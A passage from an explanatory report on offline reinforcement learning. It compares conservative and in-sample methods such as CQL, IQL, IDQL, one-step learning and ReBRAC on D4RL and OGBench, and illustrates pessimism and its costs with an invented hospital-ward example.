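| Predicted spread of next states (MOPO) | Small penalty if results are predictable | Large penalty | Depends on how the predicted spread extrapolates |
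| Disagreement between models (MOReL) | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

Only the unrecorded action should receive a large penalty. CQL gives it one, but also penalises the rare action that thousands of patients received. The two disagreement signals handle the first two cases correctly but fail to penalise the unrecorded action, which is the dangerous case. MOPO's signal partly measures randomness in outcomes rather than a lack of data. If a treatment helps half of the patients and harms the other half, the predicted spread remains large however many records there are.

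A model lets the learner simulate states that the dataset lacks. CQL adjusts Q-values only in recorded states, so it cannot lower an action's value for leading to unfamiliar states a few steps later. A simulated trajectory can reach those states during training, and if the model's uncertainty rises there, the penalty lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to them.

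## How does IQL avoid evaluating unseen actions?

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never uses the Q-values of unrecorded actions in its backups, so an error in one of them cannot enter the targets for other states. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) call this in-sample learning. CQL has to push these Q-values down because its backups do use them.

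The simplest in-sample method backs up the value of the action recorded for the next day. This is safe, but it only yields the Q-values of the behaviour policy. BCQ's rule for tables improves on this by taking a maximum over recorded actions, but it needs several actions recorded for the same state, which robot data rarely contain. IQL instead trains a separate network, *V*(*s*), on all the records. Since a network gives similar outputs for similar states, *V*(*s*) can estimate how good the better actions recorded in states similar to *s* are.

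### Three losses

The first loss fits *V* to the Q-values of recorded actions:

$$L_V=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb 1(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The indicator 𝟙(*u*<0) equals 1 if the Q-value is below *V* and 0 otherwise. A Q-value above *V* therefore has weight τ, and one below *V* has weight 1 − τ. The number that minimises this loss is called the τ-*expectile* of the Q-values. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest recorded value. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, define the expectile *m* of a random quantity *x* by an equivalent balance condition:

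$$\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\max(x-m,0)\big]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb E\big[\max(m-x,0)\big]$$

Next, IQL fits *Q* to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$L_Q=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

This target does not include a next action, recorded or otherwise. IQL alternates between these two losses without needing a policy, and the policy has no influence on the values.

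The third loss extracts the policy by weighted imitation:

$$L_\pi=-\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

The difference *Q* − *V* is the *advantage* of the action. With β = 0, every record counts equally and the policy copies the behaviour policy. A larger β makes the policy imitate mainly the recorded actions with the highest Q-values. Kostrikov and colleagues capped the exponential weight at 100 and used the lower of two Q-networks' estimates when training both *V* and the policy. A million updates took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card, about a quarter of the time their own fast version of CQL took.

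### Two recorded actions worth 0 and 10

Suppose the data contain two actions in some state, one worth 0 and the other worth 10, and the good one makes up a share *p* of the records. The balance condition becomes τ*p*(10 − *m*) = (1 − τ)(1 − *p*)*m*, so

$$m=\frac{10\,\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

If both actions are equally common, this simplifies to 10τ.

| τ | *V* if the good action makes up 50% of records | *V* if it makes up 5% |
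|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 8.4 |

At τ = 0.9, IQL's value estimate is close to the maximum in the balanced case but far below it when the good action is rare. The estimate stays at 3.2 in a larger dataset if the good action's share is still 5%. In-sample learning still depends on coverage, because it cannot find an action missing from the dataset and it undervalues a state whose best action is uncommon.

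*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) derives the policy that these values correspond to. It is obtained from the behaviour policy by multiplying each action's probability by τ if its Q-value is above *V* and by 1 − τ if it is below, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. At τ = 0.9, the good action's probability rises from 5% to 32%, which gives the policy a value of 3.2.

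The extracted policy may be a different one. The two advantages differ by 10, so with β = 1 and no cap, weighted imitation multiplies the odds of the good action by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, and the policy takes it more than 99% of the time. The low *V* does no harm in this state, but it does one step earlier, where the backup credits an action that leads here with only 3.2. If another action leads to a state worth 5, the policy will prefer that action and never reach the 10.

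Kostrikov and colleagues prove that raising τ solves this problem in the ideal case. With exact expectiles and unlimited data, *V* rises with τ, never exceeds the value of the best policy that uses only supported actions, and approaches that value as τ approaches 1. They add that a larger τ makes optimisation harder. At τ = 0.99, one Q-value above *V* has as much influence as 99 Q-values equally far below it, so a few overestimates can determine *V*. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports experiments in which a high τ lowered IQL's total return by 16.2%.

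### Luck and skill

IQL would need only one network if it applied the asymmetric loss directly to the targets *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*,*a′*), where *a′* is the recorded next action. Kostrikov and colleagues considered this version and rejected it because a high target can come from either a good action or a lucky outcome.

Suppose a risky treatment leads to a state worth either 100 or 0 with equal probability, and a steady treatment always leads to a state worth 60. Leaving rewards and discounting aside, the 0.9-expectile of the targets is 90 for the risky treatment and 60 for the steady one. The learner would choose the risky treatment, although it is worth only 50 on average. A patient can choose the treatment but not the outcome, so a policy can exploit only the variation between treatments.

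IQL uses separate losses to handle variation in outcomes and differences between treatments. The squared error in *L<sub>Q</sub>* averages over each treatment's outcomes, giving 50 and 60. The expectile in *L<sub>V</sub>* is then taken over these averages and is 59 if both treatments are equally common.

*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) describes the one-network version as risk-seeking in random environments. The separate *V* is unnecessary when every action has a fixed outcome, and in such environments the paper's experiments apply the expectile loss to the Q-network. Panahi and colleagues use a similar loss in an online algorithm, and their proof that the algorithm finds the best policy also requires fixed outcomes.

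Averaging removes luck only if there are enough outcomes to average. In the invented ward, the second dose has a Q-value of 100, based on only ten patients, against 90 for withholding it. The expectile treats that difference as a real advantage even if it is luck. A very flexible Q-network creates the same problem on a larger scale if it fits each patient's outcome separately, because *Q* then includes nearly all of the luck.

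### Is IQL pessimistic?

Descriptions of IQL differ on whether its upper expectile is conservative or optimistic. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) attributes more conservative value estimates to the upper expectile, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls τ the degree of optimism within the data's support. The second description fits the loss better, since an expectile with τ above 0.5 is never below the average of the recorded values. The expectile is conservative only compared with a maximum over all actions, including unrecorded ones.

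In the sense of the pessimistic guarantees, IQL is not pessimistic. It subtracts nothing for thin data, and its values are not lower bounds on anything when the data are finite. The ward shows where this matters and where it does not:

| State on day 2 | PEVI's low value | IQL's value, τ = 0.9 | Reason for IQL's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing more easily | 78 | 93 | Ten lucky patients pull it above 90 |
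| Kidneys strained | 43 | 60 | Clinicians always withheld the drug, so the invented 80 for giving it never enters |

IQL handles the patients with strained kidneys correctly without any penalty, because the missing records concern an action that it does not evaluate. For the other patients it makes the same mistake as BCQ's table rule. With β = 1, the extracted policy would give nearly all of them the second dose on the evidence of ten cases. (The gap of 10 and the share of 5% are the same as in the example with 0 and 10.)

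So IQL protects much better against errors from absent data than against errors from scarce data. This protection is still considerable, since errors can be largest where data are absent.

### Unseen actions in the finished policy

IQL's training never evaluates an unrecorded action, but the finished policy can still take one. Kostrikov and colleagues represented the policy as a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak. As with TD3+BC's squared penalty, fitting it to doses near 20 and 80 milligrams can put the peak at 50. Raising β does not help if both doses have the same advantage, because their weights remain equal.

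Hansen-Estruch and colleagues show the problem in a small example with three separate clusters of actions, where the fitted Gaussian misrepresents the intended policy at every β they tried. Their algorithm, IDQL, replaces weighted imitation with a diffusion model trained to imitate the behaviour policy. It draws several actions from the model and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The Q-network then has to rate generated actions, some of which may be unlike any in the data. An error in these ratings can lead to a bad decision, but it does not spread through the backups.

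Choosing the action with the highest Q-value among *all* actions is riskier. The economics survey does this for a set of ten prices and calls it equivalent to weighted imitation in the deterministic limit, but that holds only if the price with the highest Q-value is also a recorded one. In the earlier one-state example, weighted imitation copies the recorded action, while choosing the highest Q-value selects the worthless action.

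### Stopping after one improvement

A more radical way to avoid unseen actions is to evaluate only the behaviour policy. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) estimates that policy's Q-values from recorded next actions, then uses them to improve the policy just once. IQL with τ = 0.5 is one such method.

They compared three schedules in the same code, with a KL penalty that kept each policy near the recorded behaviour. The multi-step schedule repeats full rounds of evaluation and improvement. The iterative schedule alternates between single gradient steps of evaluation and improvement, as most deep algorithms do. For every entry, they tried six penalty strengths in the simulator.

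| D4RL dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert policies | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Part of the reason is that a policy becomes harder to evaluate the further it moves from the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add a second cause, which they call *iterative error exploitation*. Errors in the Q-values act like false rewards for particular state-action pairs. Each improvement step moves the policy toward these false rewards, and the next evaluation repeats the errors because it uses the same data.

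In one example, a grid has one square that always gives a reward of 1 and many others whose rewards average −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. A single visit to a bad square has a 31% chance of giving a positive reward, so some bad squares look good in the dataset. Repeated improvement moves the policy toward those squares, and the policy is best after one step.

On HalfCheetah, they also compared the iterative algorithm's Q-values with Q-values trained from scratch on fresh data. The fresh estimates became less accurate as the policy moved away from the behaviour policy, but they did not have the same upward bias. This supports the claim that reusing the data causes a separate problem.

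One step of policy improvement is not enough when a good route requires several uncommon choices in a row. For example, suppose a corridor of five states has a reward of 10 at the end, and in each state half of the recorded actions continue while the other half end the episode with no reward. The behaviour policy reaches the reward once in 32 attempts on average, so a one-step learner values entering the corridor at about 0.3 and would choose an alternative that gives an immediate reward of 2.

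IQL multiplies the value by τ in each of the five states, which makes entering worth 10τ⁵. That is 5.9 at τ = 0.9, enough to beat the alternative, but only 1.7 at τ = 0.7. (*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies IQL as a one-step method. It is closer to a multi-step one, since improvements in later states raise the values of earlier ones.)

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on data from a U-shaped maze, using one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A quarter of all moves ended in a random square. The one-step values fell quickly with distance from the goal and gave a poor policy, while IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the optimal values.

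### The AntMaze results of 2021

The same difference appeared in AntMaze, where the four-legged robot has to join pieces of different recorded routes. Each maze has two datasets, and the scores are percentages of successful attempts.

| Maze and dataset | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 0.3 | 10.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 0.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
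| Large, "play" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |

On one of the two small-maze datasets, CQL scored 84% and IQL 62%. On the nine walking and running datasets, where many recorded trajectories are good, the totals were nearly equal, at 685 for the one-step method, 692 for IQL and 699 for CQL. Kostrikov and colleagues ran IQL with τ = 0.9 and β = 10 in the mazes but τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for walking and running. By 2023, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues had reported higher scores for IDQL on the same benchmark.

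### Several small steps with the same Q-values

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues returned to the question of whether one step is enough, but with a different kind of step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' multi-step schedule evaluates each new policy before improving it again. Choi and colleagues instead train a chain of policies against one shared critic, keeping each policy close to the one before it, and use only the last. They divide a total step size *T* equally among *K* policies to compare one large step with several small ones.

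A chain of steps can reach policies that no single step can. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, the recorded action is (1, 1), and the learned value is −½(*x*₁² + 2*x*₂²), which is highest at (0, 0). One step of size *h*, with a penalty on squared distance from its starting point, leads to (1/(1+*h*), 1/(1+2*h*)). Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step needs *h* = 3 to bring the first number to 1/4, which makes the second number 1/7 instead of 1/9. This example does not show that the additional policies are better.

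The four-policy version of TD3+BC tolerated a much weaker pull toward the data than the original, but the reason is less clear. Choi and colleagues ran a control in which the third and fourth policies stayed close to the first policy instead of their immediate predecessor. On average this made almost no difference. The chain, in which each policy stays close to its predecessor, scored 0.7 points lower than the control, with a 95% interval from 10.6 lower to 8.1 higher. On individual datasets, the chain scored anywhere from 25 points higher to 33 points lower.

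Another possible explanation is that splitting the step makes the first policy more cautious, and in this version of TD3+BC the first policy supplies the actions for the backups. In a separate comparison, the first policy's actions were usually closer to the recorded ones than ordinary TD3+BC's actions were at the same *T*. Choi and colleagues did not measure whether this made the critic more accurate.

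IQL allows a cleaner test because its values do not depend on the policy, so only the extraction changes. After weighted imitation, further steps helped on one Hopper dataset from a training run. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single extraction step performed well at *T* = 1.5, but performance collapsed with longer chains of steps. A different extraction rule follows the slope of the Q-values and adds an imitation term. With this rule, longer chains raised the average over nine datasets at intermediate step sizes but not at the largest. On the two expert datasets, it failed at *T* = 1.5 even with a single step.

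## How well do the conservative methods perform, and why?

Most of the scores in the last three sections come from D4RL, the benchmark that Justin Fu and others released in 2020. Its main datasets cover simulated robots that walk or run, a four-legged robot that moves through mazes, and a robotic hand that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. For the walking robots, "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data, and the "replay" datasets contain the data an agent collected while it was learning.

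The score for the walking robots and the hand is

$$100\times\frac{\text{policy's return}-\text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return}-\text{random policy's return}}$$

A policy that does better than the reference expert scores above 100. Maze scores are success rates in percent.

Good methods now score about the same on many of the walking datasets. TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and the newer ReBRAC all score between 109 and 113 on the medium-expert data for Walker2d. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the walking tasks saturated and see no notable progress on them since the Q-network ensembles of 2021. Researchers still use these tasks, as Choi and colleagues did in September 2026.

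### Four methods on the same datasets

Tarasov and colleagues built ReBRAC by adding design details from other recent work to TD3+BC. They chose settings for ReBRAC, TD3+BC and IQL separately on each dataset using four random seeds, then trained with the best settings on ten new seeds. They took CQL's scores from other papers. They did not test BCQ, so TD3+BC is the only method in the table that relies purely on a policy constraint.

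| | TD3+BC | CQL (copied) | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 walking and running datasets | 70.3 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| 6 maze datasets | 28.7 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 76.8 |
| 12 robotic-hand datasets | 49.9 | 40.3 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Settings tried per dataset | up to 5 | unknown | 20 | 16 to 20 |

Tarasov and colleagues also tuned ReBRAC's learning rates for the mazes. The CQL column is the least reliable because its figures for the four larger mazes match those in Kostrikov and colleagues' 2021 table, and Tarasov and colleagues warn that earlier studies often used a faulty version of the maze data.

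The averages are taken over training runs that differ widely. On one of the large-maze datasets, ReBRAC scored 60 and IQL 43, but ReBRAC's standard deviation across the ten seeds was 26. The gap between the two scores is only about twice its standard error.

All this tuning required running policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do. Tarasov and colleagues also calculated the expected score for a user who picks settings at random and can test only a few of the resulting policies. With a single policy, IQL scores higher than ReBRAC on the walking datasets (65 against 62) and on the hand (53 against 44), but ReBRAC scores much higher in the mazes (68 against 30). ReBRAC leads in all three groups once the user can test three policies and keep the best. TD3+BC scores only 50, 24 and 7 with a single policy, so its usual results depend heavily on choosing the right setting.

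### How much of the gain comes from design details?

Like TD3+BC, ReBRAC pulls the policy toward recorded actions. It also subtracts a penalty for distance from the recorded next action in the backup, which makes the value estimates more conservative. Its other changes have no direct connection with pessimism. It uses three hidden layers instead of two, layer normalisation in the Q-networks, larger training batches for the walking robots and a discount factor of 0.999 in the mazes. Removing one component at a time shows which of them matter:

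| Version | Walking and running | Mazes | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| Without the penalty in the backup | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| Without the third layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 |
| Without layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| Without the pull toward recorded actions | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 |

ReBRAC fails on almost every task without the term that keeps its policy close to the actions in the dataset, but TD3+BC already had this term in 2021. The penalty that ReBRAC adds to the backup makes little difference. Nearly all of ReBRAC's lead over TD3+BC therefore comes from the network and the training settings.

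The discount factor matters in the mazes because an episode can last 1,000 steps and the only reward comes at the end. Over that many steps, a factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward to about 0.004% of its size, while 0.999 keeps about 37%. Going back to 0.99 lowers ReBRAC's maze score from 75 to 21. But changing only the discount factor in TD3+BC does not help, so the higher factor works in combination with ReBRAC's other changes.

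Layer normalisation may reduce the same error that pessimism addresses. Tarasov and colleagues cite a parallel study in which it helped to prevent extreme extrapolation of Q-values. It does not remove the error, since ReBRAC uses layer normalisation and still needs the pull toward recorded actions.

These results make it hard to attribute a difference of several points to an algorithm's main idea. CQL's original networks also had three layers, and according to Tarasov and colleagues, Fujimoto and Gu found that CQL performs poorly without its own implementation details. Tarasov and colleagues applied ReBRAC's changes only to TD3+BC, so we can't tell from their study how IQL or CQL would score with them.

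### Is value learning the bottleneck?

Most of the methods in this report try to improve the Q-values. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* whether performance depends more on the next step, policy extraction. They used methods that first learn values without a policy, so they could extract different policies from the same Q-values. They also varied the amount of data for each step separately and tuned the extraction settings for every combination. They did 15,488 training runs on eight tasks.

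They compared three ways to extract a policy. One was the weighted imitation that IQL uses. Another followed the slope of the Q-values while staying close to recorded actions, as TD3+BC does. The last drew several actions from a cloned policy and took the one with the highest Q-value. These are some of the average scores across all amounts of data:

| Task | Value learning | Weighted imitation | Slope plus imitation | Best of several samples |
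|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | One-step | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze | One-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the walking task, changing the extraction rule nearly doubles the score, while changing the value learning hardly affects it. In the maze, the score depends mainly on the value learning, because one-step values are useless there under any extraction rule. Following the value function's slope matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings, and Park and colleagues advise against weighted imitation altogether.

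There are several proposed explanations for the weakness of weighted imitation. It can only blend recorded actions, while following the slope of the value estimate can move somewhat beyond them. It also concentrates on a few records. If β is 1, a record with an advantage of 10 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with an advantage of 2. On the smallest maze dataset, this led to severe overfitting. Every weight is also positive, so a flexible network trained on few data can raise the probability of bad recorded actions along with the good ones.

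All of the study's value-learning methods avoid unrecorded actions in their backups, which prevents the feedback loop that ruined DDPG on Hopper. The losses that remain often come from the policy, but this is not evidence that errors in the Q-values are harmless.

### States that the data do not contain

A policy can also fail because it reaches states unlike any in its training data, which a restriction on actions cannot fully prevent.

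Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks, then let them continue learning online. During the online phase, they measured how far each agent's actions were from an expert's on three sets of states: the training states, other states from the same dataset, and the states the agent itself visited. In many of the tasks, the agent's performance improved and its error on visited states fell, while its errors on the other two sets stayed flat.

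Online data come from the states the agent visits, so one would expect the greatest improvement there. Performance improved a lot without any change in the agent's decisions in the recorded states, so poor decisions in those states were probably not the main obstacle. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on the recorded states.

One remedy is broader data. When Park and colleagues added more noise to an expert's actions during data collection, the actions became worse but the data covered more states. IQL generally learned better policies from the noisier data. Expert data cover few states beyond those the expert visits, and a policy that imitates the expert imperfectly soon reaches other states. Park and colleagues recommend concentrating the extra coverage on states that a good policy is likely to visit.

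Another remedy changes the policy only while it is in use. After the policy picks an action, the program moves it a little in the direction that raises its Q-value:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Moving the policy's actions a small step toward higher Q-values improved on ordinary IQL in many of eight tasks. This seems to contradict pessimism because it relies on the Q-network in states where data may be missing, but the step is small and, as with IDQL, an error in it does not spread through the backups. The step also uses some information that weighted imitation leaves unused, so the gain need not come entirely from better decisions in unfamiliar states. The step size β is another setting to choose.

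### OGBench

OGBench, a benchmark from 2025, has harder tasks. Its datasets show robots moving around or handling objects without a particular aim, and the learner must work out how to reach whatever goal the tester names. The data rarely show an efficient route to that goal, so the learner has to combine parts of different recordings.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on 30 OGBench tasks with five seeds. The paper's own method works much like IDQL. A cloned policy proposes several actions, and a separately trained Q-network picks one. The table gives success rates in percent.

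| Environment | Cloning | IQL | Cloned proposals, IQL's Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 25 | 31 | 34 |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 7 | 19 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball | 15 | 78 | 93 |
| Arm moving two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 |
| Arm with several kinds of objects | 31 | 64 | 71 |
| Arm solving a button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 |
| Average | 14 | 48 | 68 |

The methods in both IQL columns learn values with the same rule, so policy extraction again seems to explain the difference. TRL, a recent method designed for long tasks, averaged 51%. Most of the team work at a robotics company and were testing their own method, so independent results would be useful.

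A control experiment with the two cubes shows that the gain depends on the Q-values. Choosing at random among 32 proposals succeeded in 7% of attempts, no better than plain cloning. Choosing the proposal with the highest Q-value succeeded in 62% of attempts with 32 proposals and 77% with four, so too many proposals can hurt, as with BCQ.

### A billion transitions are not enough

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve the hardest OGBench tasks: moving eight cubes, completing two large button puzzles and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also made the tasks easier by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images and removing test goals that might require unfamiliar behaviour.

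One study trained a cloned policy, IQL, a contrastive method that avoids Bellman backups, and SAC with an imitation term, using four seeds each. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network with 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, did not solve the problem either. The same algorithms could handle fewer cubes with data from the same scripted policy, which suggests that the data were good enough.

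Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks, or *horizon*, because errors accumulate from one Bellman backup to the next. They isolated this effect in a toy problem, a row of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, so pessimism was unnecessary.

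Suppose every backup in the longest row adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. After 4,096 backups, the estimate at the start is off by about 410. A learner that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate needs only 64 backups, so its estimate is off by 6.4. The experiments showed this pattern. Single-step and 64-step learners fitted their own targets about equally well, but the single-step Q-values were much less accurate, especially in states far from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

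On the OGBench tasks, adding up several recorded rewards also improved SAC with imitation considerably. Splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other moving toward it, helped on different tasks, including the one with eight cubes. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA, the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not fully master any of them. One drawback of using longer recorded stretches is that it assumes the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short distances.

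Good coverage does not guarantee a good policy in practice. The guarantees in the earlier sections contain factors that grow with the horizon, but they assume that the learner fits each backup accurately enough to keep the total error small. Deep networks do not seem to fit backups that accurately over thousands of steps.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high score does not prove that a method learned from the rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested agents trained on three kinds of wrong reward: zero at every step, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. The experiments included about 16,000 agents, trained on D4RL and on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The algorithms included PSPI, CQL, IQL and ATAC, another method with a pessimistic guarantee.

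On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, ATAC and PSPI produced policies that hopped or walked well when trained with wrong rewards. These policies often outperformed behavior cloning, and in a few cases they outperformed policies trained by the same algorithm with the true reward. IQL and CQL also sometimes did well with wrong rewards, and IQL was more robust to them than CQL.

The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings mostly show good hopping. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learner assigns the worst possible value, −100, to whatever follows the end of a recording. If every recorded reward is zero, a movement that leads to a fall in ten steps is worth about −90, while one that keeps the robot upright for another 500 steps is worth about −0.7. The learner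 therefore keeps the robot hopping, because this delays reaching situations the data doesn't cover.

Even negative rewards need not change this. If each recorded step costs 0.5, the fall after ten steps is worth −95 and another 500 steps of hopping are worth −50. An online learner with the same rewards would discover that falling ends the costs, but the pessimistic learner has no record of what happens after a fall. (The researchers removed the transitions that marked the end of an episode from these datasets.)

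The paper calls this tendency a survival instinct. It proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward it was given while staying within the support of the data in the long run. If every policy that stays there is good, the reward hardly matters. Cloning has no such long-term constraint, so it can copy an action that appears in the data but leads to the end of a recording.

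The effect disappears when there are good and bad ways to stay within the data. In HalfCheetah, all recordings have the same length, and wrong rewards generally gave no better results than cloning. On its medium-expert data, scores fell as the rewards became more misleading. The replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d contain a wider range of behaviour, and wrong rewards usually led to worse policies than true ones there too. Broader coverage can thus make a learner more dependent on correct rewards, although it also allows better policies.

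For anyone reading a benchmark table, the useful comparison is between the same algorithm's scores with true and wrong rewards. The paper turns this into a measure of how much the data help:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\}}$$

Here *Ĵ*\* is the estimated best possible return, and the other terms are the algorithm's returns after training on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the bias is 5. If the worst is 20, the bias is 1.25, and a high score with the true reward is much better evidence that the algorithm used that reward. With ATAC, the estimated bias was infinite for the expert data on Hopper and Walker2d, so a good score on those datasets is almost no evidence of learning from rewards.

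### When does imitation do as well?

Kumar, Hong and colleagues' 2022 theory predicts that using rewards helps most with noisy data and long tasks, and that behavioral cloning is hard to beat on expert data. V-D4RL, a version of D4RL with camera images, allows a comparison across levels of data quality. Tarasov and colleagues tuned ReBRAC on two seeds, ran it on five others, and took the cloning and CQL scores from the original V-D4RL paper.

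| Data | Walker: cloning | Walker: CQL | Walker: ReBRAC | Humanoid: cloning | Humanoid: ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, from a training run | 17 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 16 |
| Medium | 41 | 15 | 53 | 14 | 9 |
| Medium-expert | 48 | 56 | 93 | 17 | 8 |
| Expert | 92 | 90 | 81 | 6 | 3 |

The Walker results fit the theory quite well. ReBRAC gains most on mixtures of good and bad behaviour, where it can use the rewards to tell which parts to copy, and cloning is best on pure expert data. On the humanoid robot, cloning beats ReBRAC at every level above random. The humanoid is harder to control, and all the methods scored low on it, which suggests they had trouble learning even the recorded behaviour. Across all 15 datasets, cloning averaged 30, CQL 22 and ReBRAC 36.

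On OGBench, where the recordings are aimless but varied, IQL averaged 48%, far above cloning's 14%. On Meta-World, where the datasets contained ten successful demonstrations and 100 noisy versions of them per task, cloning often beat offline reinforcement learning that used the true reward. To outperform cloning, offline reinforcement learning therefore needs data with better alternatives in states that the policy will visit, not just noise, and the algorithm has to estimate the values of those alternatives over the full length of the task.

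Park and colleagues note that when people can choose which data to collect, gathering more expert demonstrations for imitation often works better in practice than offline reinforcement learning. Their advice to gather varied data applies to people who intend to train a value function.

### What the simulators leave out

Every score in this section comes from a simulator, where the developers could run each policy as often as they liked. They used these runs to choose settings and detect failures.

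The simulated robot tasks also lack some of the hospital ward's difficulties. Their recorded states usually contain everything that determines what happens next, while a clinician may have reacted to something that was never recorded. The physics is largely predictable, so an action rarely looks good through luck alone, as a risky second dose might if ten patients happened to survive it. A method that ignores the number of records can therefore still get a high score on Hopper.

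Lee and colleagues' diuretic study used real patients' records but had no comparison group of patients treated according to the learned policy.

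## What does pessimism cost?

In the invented ward, PEVI withheld the second dose because only ten patients had received it. All ten survived. If that was luck, withholding the dose was wise. But if the dose really saves everyone in that state, ten in every hundred patients will die under the policy who would have lived with the dose, since only 90% survive without it. Ten records are too few to tell which is true, and a hospital that follows the policy will never collect more because it won't give the second dose in that state.

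### Good actions left unused

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how CQL performs when good behaviour is scarce. They mixed random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah in five proportions, from 50% to 90% random, with a million transitions in every mixture. They trained CQL on each mixture with four seeds, and its performance fell as the share of random data grew.

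CQL's penalty is one reason to expect this. If the expert's action makes up a share *p* of the records in some state, a policy that always takes it has a chi-squared distance of (1 − *p*)/*p* from the data. The distance is 1 at a share of 50% and 9 at 10%, so the penalty for following the expert is nine times as large. However, the number of expert records also fell, from 500,000 to 100,000, and any learner might do worse with fewer of them. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

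Zhang and colleagues' own method samples rare kinds of transitions more often and penalizes only the part of a chi-squared distance above a tolerance Δ. With Δ = 2, a distance of 9 gets the penalty that 7 did before, and a distance of 1 gets none. They report better scores than earlier methods on most tasks. But where the penalty is zero, nothing offsets sampling error, so the estimate can again be too high by chance.

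In August 2026, Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying CQL's penalty weight, α, while keeping the data fixed on OGBench's two-cube task, Cube Double. For each of 32 recorded states, they drew 1,000 actions from the learned policy and counted how many fell outside the region that holds about 95% of a cloned policy's actions. The count was lowest at α = 2, but the success rate was highest at α = 10. Above α = 10, success declined and the policy did not move any closer to the data.

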